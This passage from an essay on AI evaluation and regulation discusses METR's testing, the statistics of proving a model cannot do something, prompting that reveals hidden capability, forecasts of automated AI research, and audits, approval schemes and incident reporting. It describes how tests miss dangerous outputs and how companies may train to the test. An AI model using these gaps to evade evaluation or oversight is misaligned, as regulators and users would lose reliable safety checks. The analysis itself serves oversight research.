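AI testers can repeat an experiment far more easily than the NACA or the MRC could. A model is a computer file, so testers can run a thousand identical copies at once, and none of them wears out. METR runs each task six times and says the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, though software breakdowns and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. The streptomycin trial took six months to produce its first result, and nobody could run it again on the same patients.

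The statistical methods also already exist. Fithian analysed METR's data with item-response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model for questionnaires. Because METR publishes its data and code, outsiders can look for errors within weeks. METR also finds some errors itself. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

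The biggest potential time saving is from AI, which could do some of the research. ErnestScribbler's analysis is a small example, since AI wrote practically all of its code.

Larger experiments are less encouraging. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and a large computing budget. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

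METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI can already help people code and run tests faster, but as of late 2026 it is poor at deciding what to test. Models could improve at this quickly, as they have at most things, although designing a good evaluation is harder to train for than programming because nobody can check the answer automatically.

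Even if evaluation methods improve, they may not keep up, because AI also speeds up the development of new models. Suppose that validating a test takes 12 months of research and then 12 months of waiting for outcomes in real use, and that the test stays useful for 24 months. The result arrives just in time. If AI makes all research twice as fast, the research takes six months and the test stays useful for only 12. But the outcomes still take 12 months to arrive, so validation takes 18 months and the result comes too late.

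How long it takes to validate an AI evaluation depends on the harm it tests for. Chatbots have so many users that a mistake made once in 10,000 conversations will show up within hours, so researchers could validate a test for it very quickly. For a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, they might wait years for a real case to check it against, and nobody wants such a case to occur.

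### Showing what a model cannot do

AI models also change faster than drugs or aircraft. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's latest models on 9 November. Airlines flew the DC-3 for decades after the NACA tested it, so the test results stayed useful. By the end of a year-long study of an AI model, its developer would have replaced the model several times.

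People also use a general-purpose model for things its developers never considered. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that when other companies adapt the model for their own products, they can introduce new risks or weaken its safety features.

Regulators often want to know what a model cannot do. Suppose testers try 10,000 times to get dangerous instructions from a model and fail every time. If their attempts are a fair sample of what users will ask, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to about 30,000 successes in 100 million requests. Someone who wants the instructions will also search for whatever wording works, so a random sample of requests underestimates the danger.

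An unchanged model can also turn out to be more capable than its testers thought. Apollo Research's call for a science of evals gives an example. Google set a record of 90% on MMLU, partly by prompting its model in a new way. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat that score with a new way of prompting GPT-4, which had been on sale for nine months. GPT-4's original score was therefore not the limit of its ability.

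Readers of Apollo's post argued about whether this makes aviation a bad model for AI. One pointed out that an aircraft's maker has to show that the plane can safely fly some distance, not that it could never fly further under any circumstances. AI evaluation often requires the second kind of proof.

Another reader thought that Apollo was asking for too much. Very few safety standards require proof that no dangerous set-up exists. Engineers design and test an aircraft for the conditions they know it will meet, and keep it within them. The reader suggested doing the same for AI by controlling where it operates, and otherwise looking for demonstrations of danger, which are much easier to produce than proofs of safety and may be enough to make governments act. But the reader saw a weakness in the comparison, which is that a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of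 the conditions an aircraft meets, while no such short list describes what a chatbot's users might type.

Apollo replied that people will treat a failure to find danger as evidence of safety even if testers warn them not to, especially when a product's release depends on the result. Testers therefore need to know how strongly a negative result supports safety. Apollo also thought the reader had misdescribed what it wanted from aviation. It meant statements such as how often a wing material breaks within a given temperature range, and it thought AI researchers should at least try to capture most of the variation, even if they might fail. The reader answered that if a model is dangerous, a team of skilled testers will probably find a way to show it.

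Both sides have a point, but about different situations. A demonstration is enough to justify stopping a model, but a regulator who has to approve one needs to know what it means when testers find nothing, and nobody has measured whether the reader's confidence in skilled testers is justified. Apollo suggests reporting how much computing the testers used before they got the behaviour, which is a partial answer. Others can check a claim such as "the best known method failed after a million dollars of computing", although a better method could overturn it the next day.

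Operating limits look like the more practical idea for now. A company can't list everything people might ask a model, but it can control which files the model may open, whether it can reach the internet and how much money it can spend. Testers could then concentrate on what the model does within those limits. However, the limits also make the model less general, and customers are paying for a general-purpose model.

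### How much time is there?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have written widely on exaggerated claims about AI, expect its effects on society to take decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to change how they work. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but its use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

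Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool, which the company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

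If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the time available to develop evaluations is different for each use of AI, and a hospital regulator can refuse a diagnostic tool until someone has validated a test for it. They argue that this holds however fast AI methods improve, because benefits and risks come mainly from using AI. The argument is strong for medicine and aviation, where regulators already have that power. It is weaker for AI companies' use of their own models, which doesn't require a safety regulator's approval, and for criminals, who won't seek approval.

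The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects far less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather use on its own than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

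The forecasters' main new evidence was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They concluded that their model's predictions had been too slow. It would have been equally natural to doubt the measurement, and METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

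Other forecasters are more cautious. In October, FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report by the end of 2027 that a model had crossed one of its two thresholds for automating AI research. The company's latest model had reached neither. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. But cautious forecasts have done badly lately. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By November, the best models were already at about 40.

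The historical record suggests that a field's measurements have a 10% to 20% chance of maturing in any given decade. At that rate, AI evaluation has only a 1% to 2% chance of maturing by the end of 2027, so if Lifland and colleagues are right, it will almost certainly mature too late. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that slow adoption leaves thirty years, the chance rises to between 27% and 49%, which is still less than even.

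### Regulating before the measurements are ready

Governments regulated drugs and aircraft for decades before they could measure safety well, so they could do the same with AI. The main proposals for regulating AI are audits, approval before release, incident reporting and rules about process. All of them need some measurement, but some need more than others.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits that check AI companies' safety claims. The first level matches the best current practice. They want leading companies to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and make them rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically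 when conditions change, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

An audit needs a clear standard and enough access to check whether it has been met. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard the access requirement is to meet. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, but it had the right to remove confidential information from the published report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they relied on hidden evidence. That is much better than nothing, but readers have to trust METR that the evidence supports the conclusions. An audit also can't fix a bad test. If an auditor had confirmed that Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions test, the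 cars would still have polluted just as much.

Approval schemes depend the most on measurement. *Certified Safe* proposes one modeled on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The model could go on sale only after passing them all. The proposal names the requirements and the experiments among its main difficulties, and AI evaluation lacks both. Without them, a regulator would have to refuse every model or approve models on results that might be meaningless.

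Companies would also train their models for whatever the experiments measured. Keeping the questions secret may help, but only partly. When Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI companies, customers and regulators, secret tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The best argument for requiring approval is that it could create the missing science. The FDA's power to refuse drugs helped to create a supply of controlled trials, but that took years even though the method already existed.

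Incident reporting needs the least to get started. Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring companies to report a short list of severe, clearly defined events and letting anyone report lesser harms voluntarily. A system that demanded reports of everything could be overwhelmed by poor ones, much as AI-invented flaws have burdened the US database of software flaws. The reports would also give evaluators the real-world outcomes they need to validate their tests.

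Incident reports alone don't give a rate, so a regulator who sees thirty incidents with one model and ten with another learns little about which is safer without also knowing how much people use each. Reports also won't always identify the cause, since a person who acts on bad medical advice from a chatbot may never mention the chatbot. The most serious limitation is that somebody has to be harmed, or nearly harmed, first. This is tolerable for harms that start small and recur, but a report would come too late to prevent a harm that could kill thousands of people the first time.

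To enforce process rules, such as a duty to test a model before release and keep records, an inspector only needs to be able to see whether the company did the work. But a company can follow every step and still build something dangerous, as is also true of aviation software.

Some rules can rely on quantities that are already easy to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the trading halts that US regulators introduced after the flash crash of 2010. A fall in price triggers these halts, so nobody has to understand the trading programs. A government could similarly require a person to approve any payment above $500 by an AI agent, and check compliance using bank records. Such limits work only where someone has foreseen the danger and can monitor the activity that would cause it. A payment limit, for example, would not stop a model from giving a user instructions for making a weapon.
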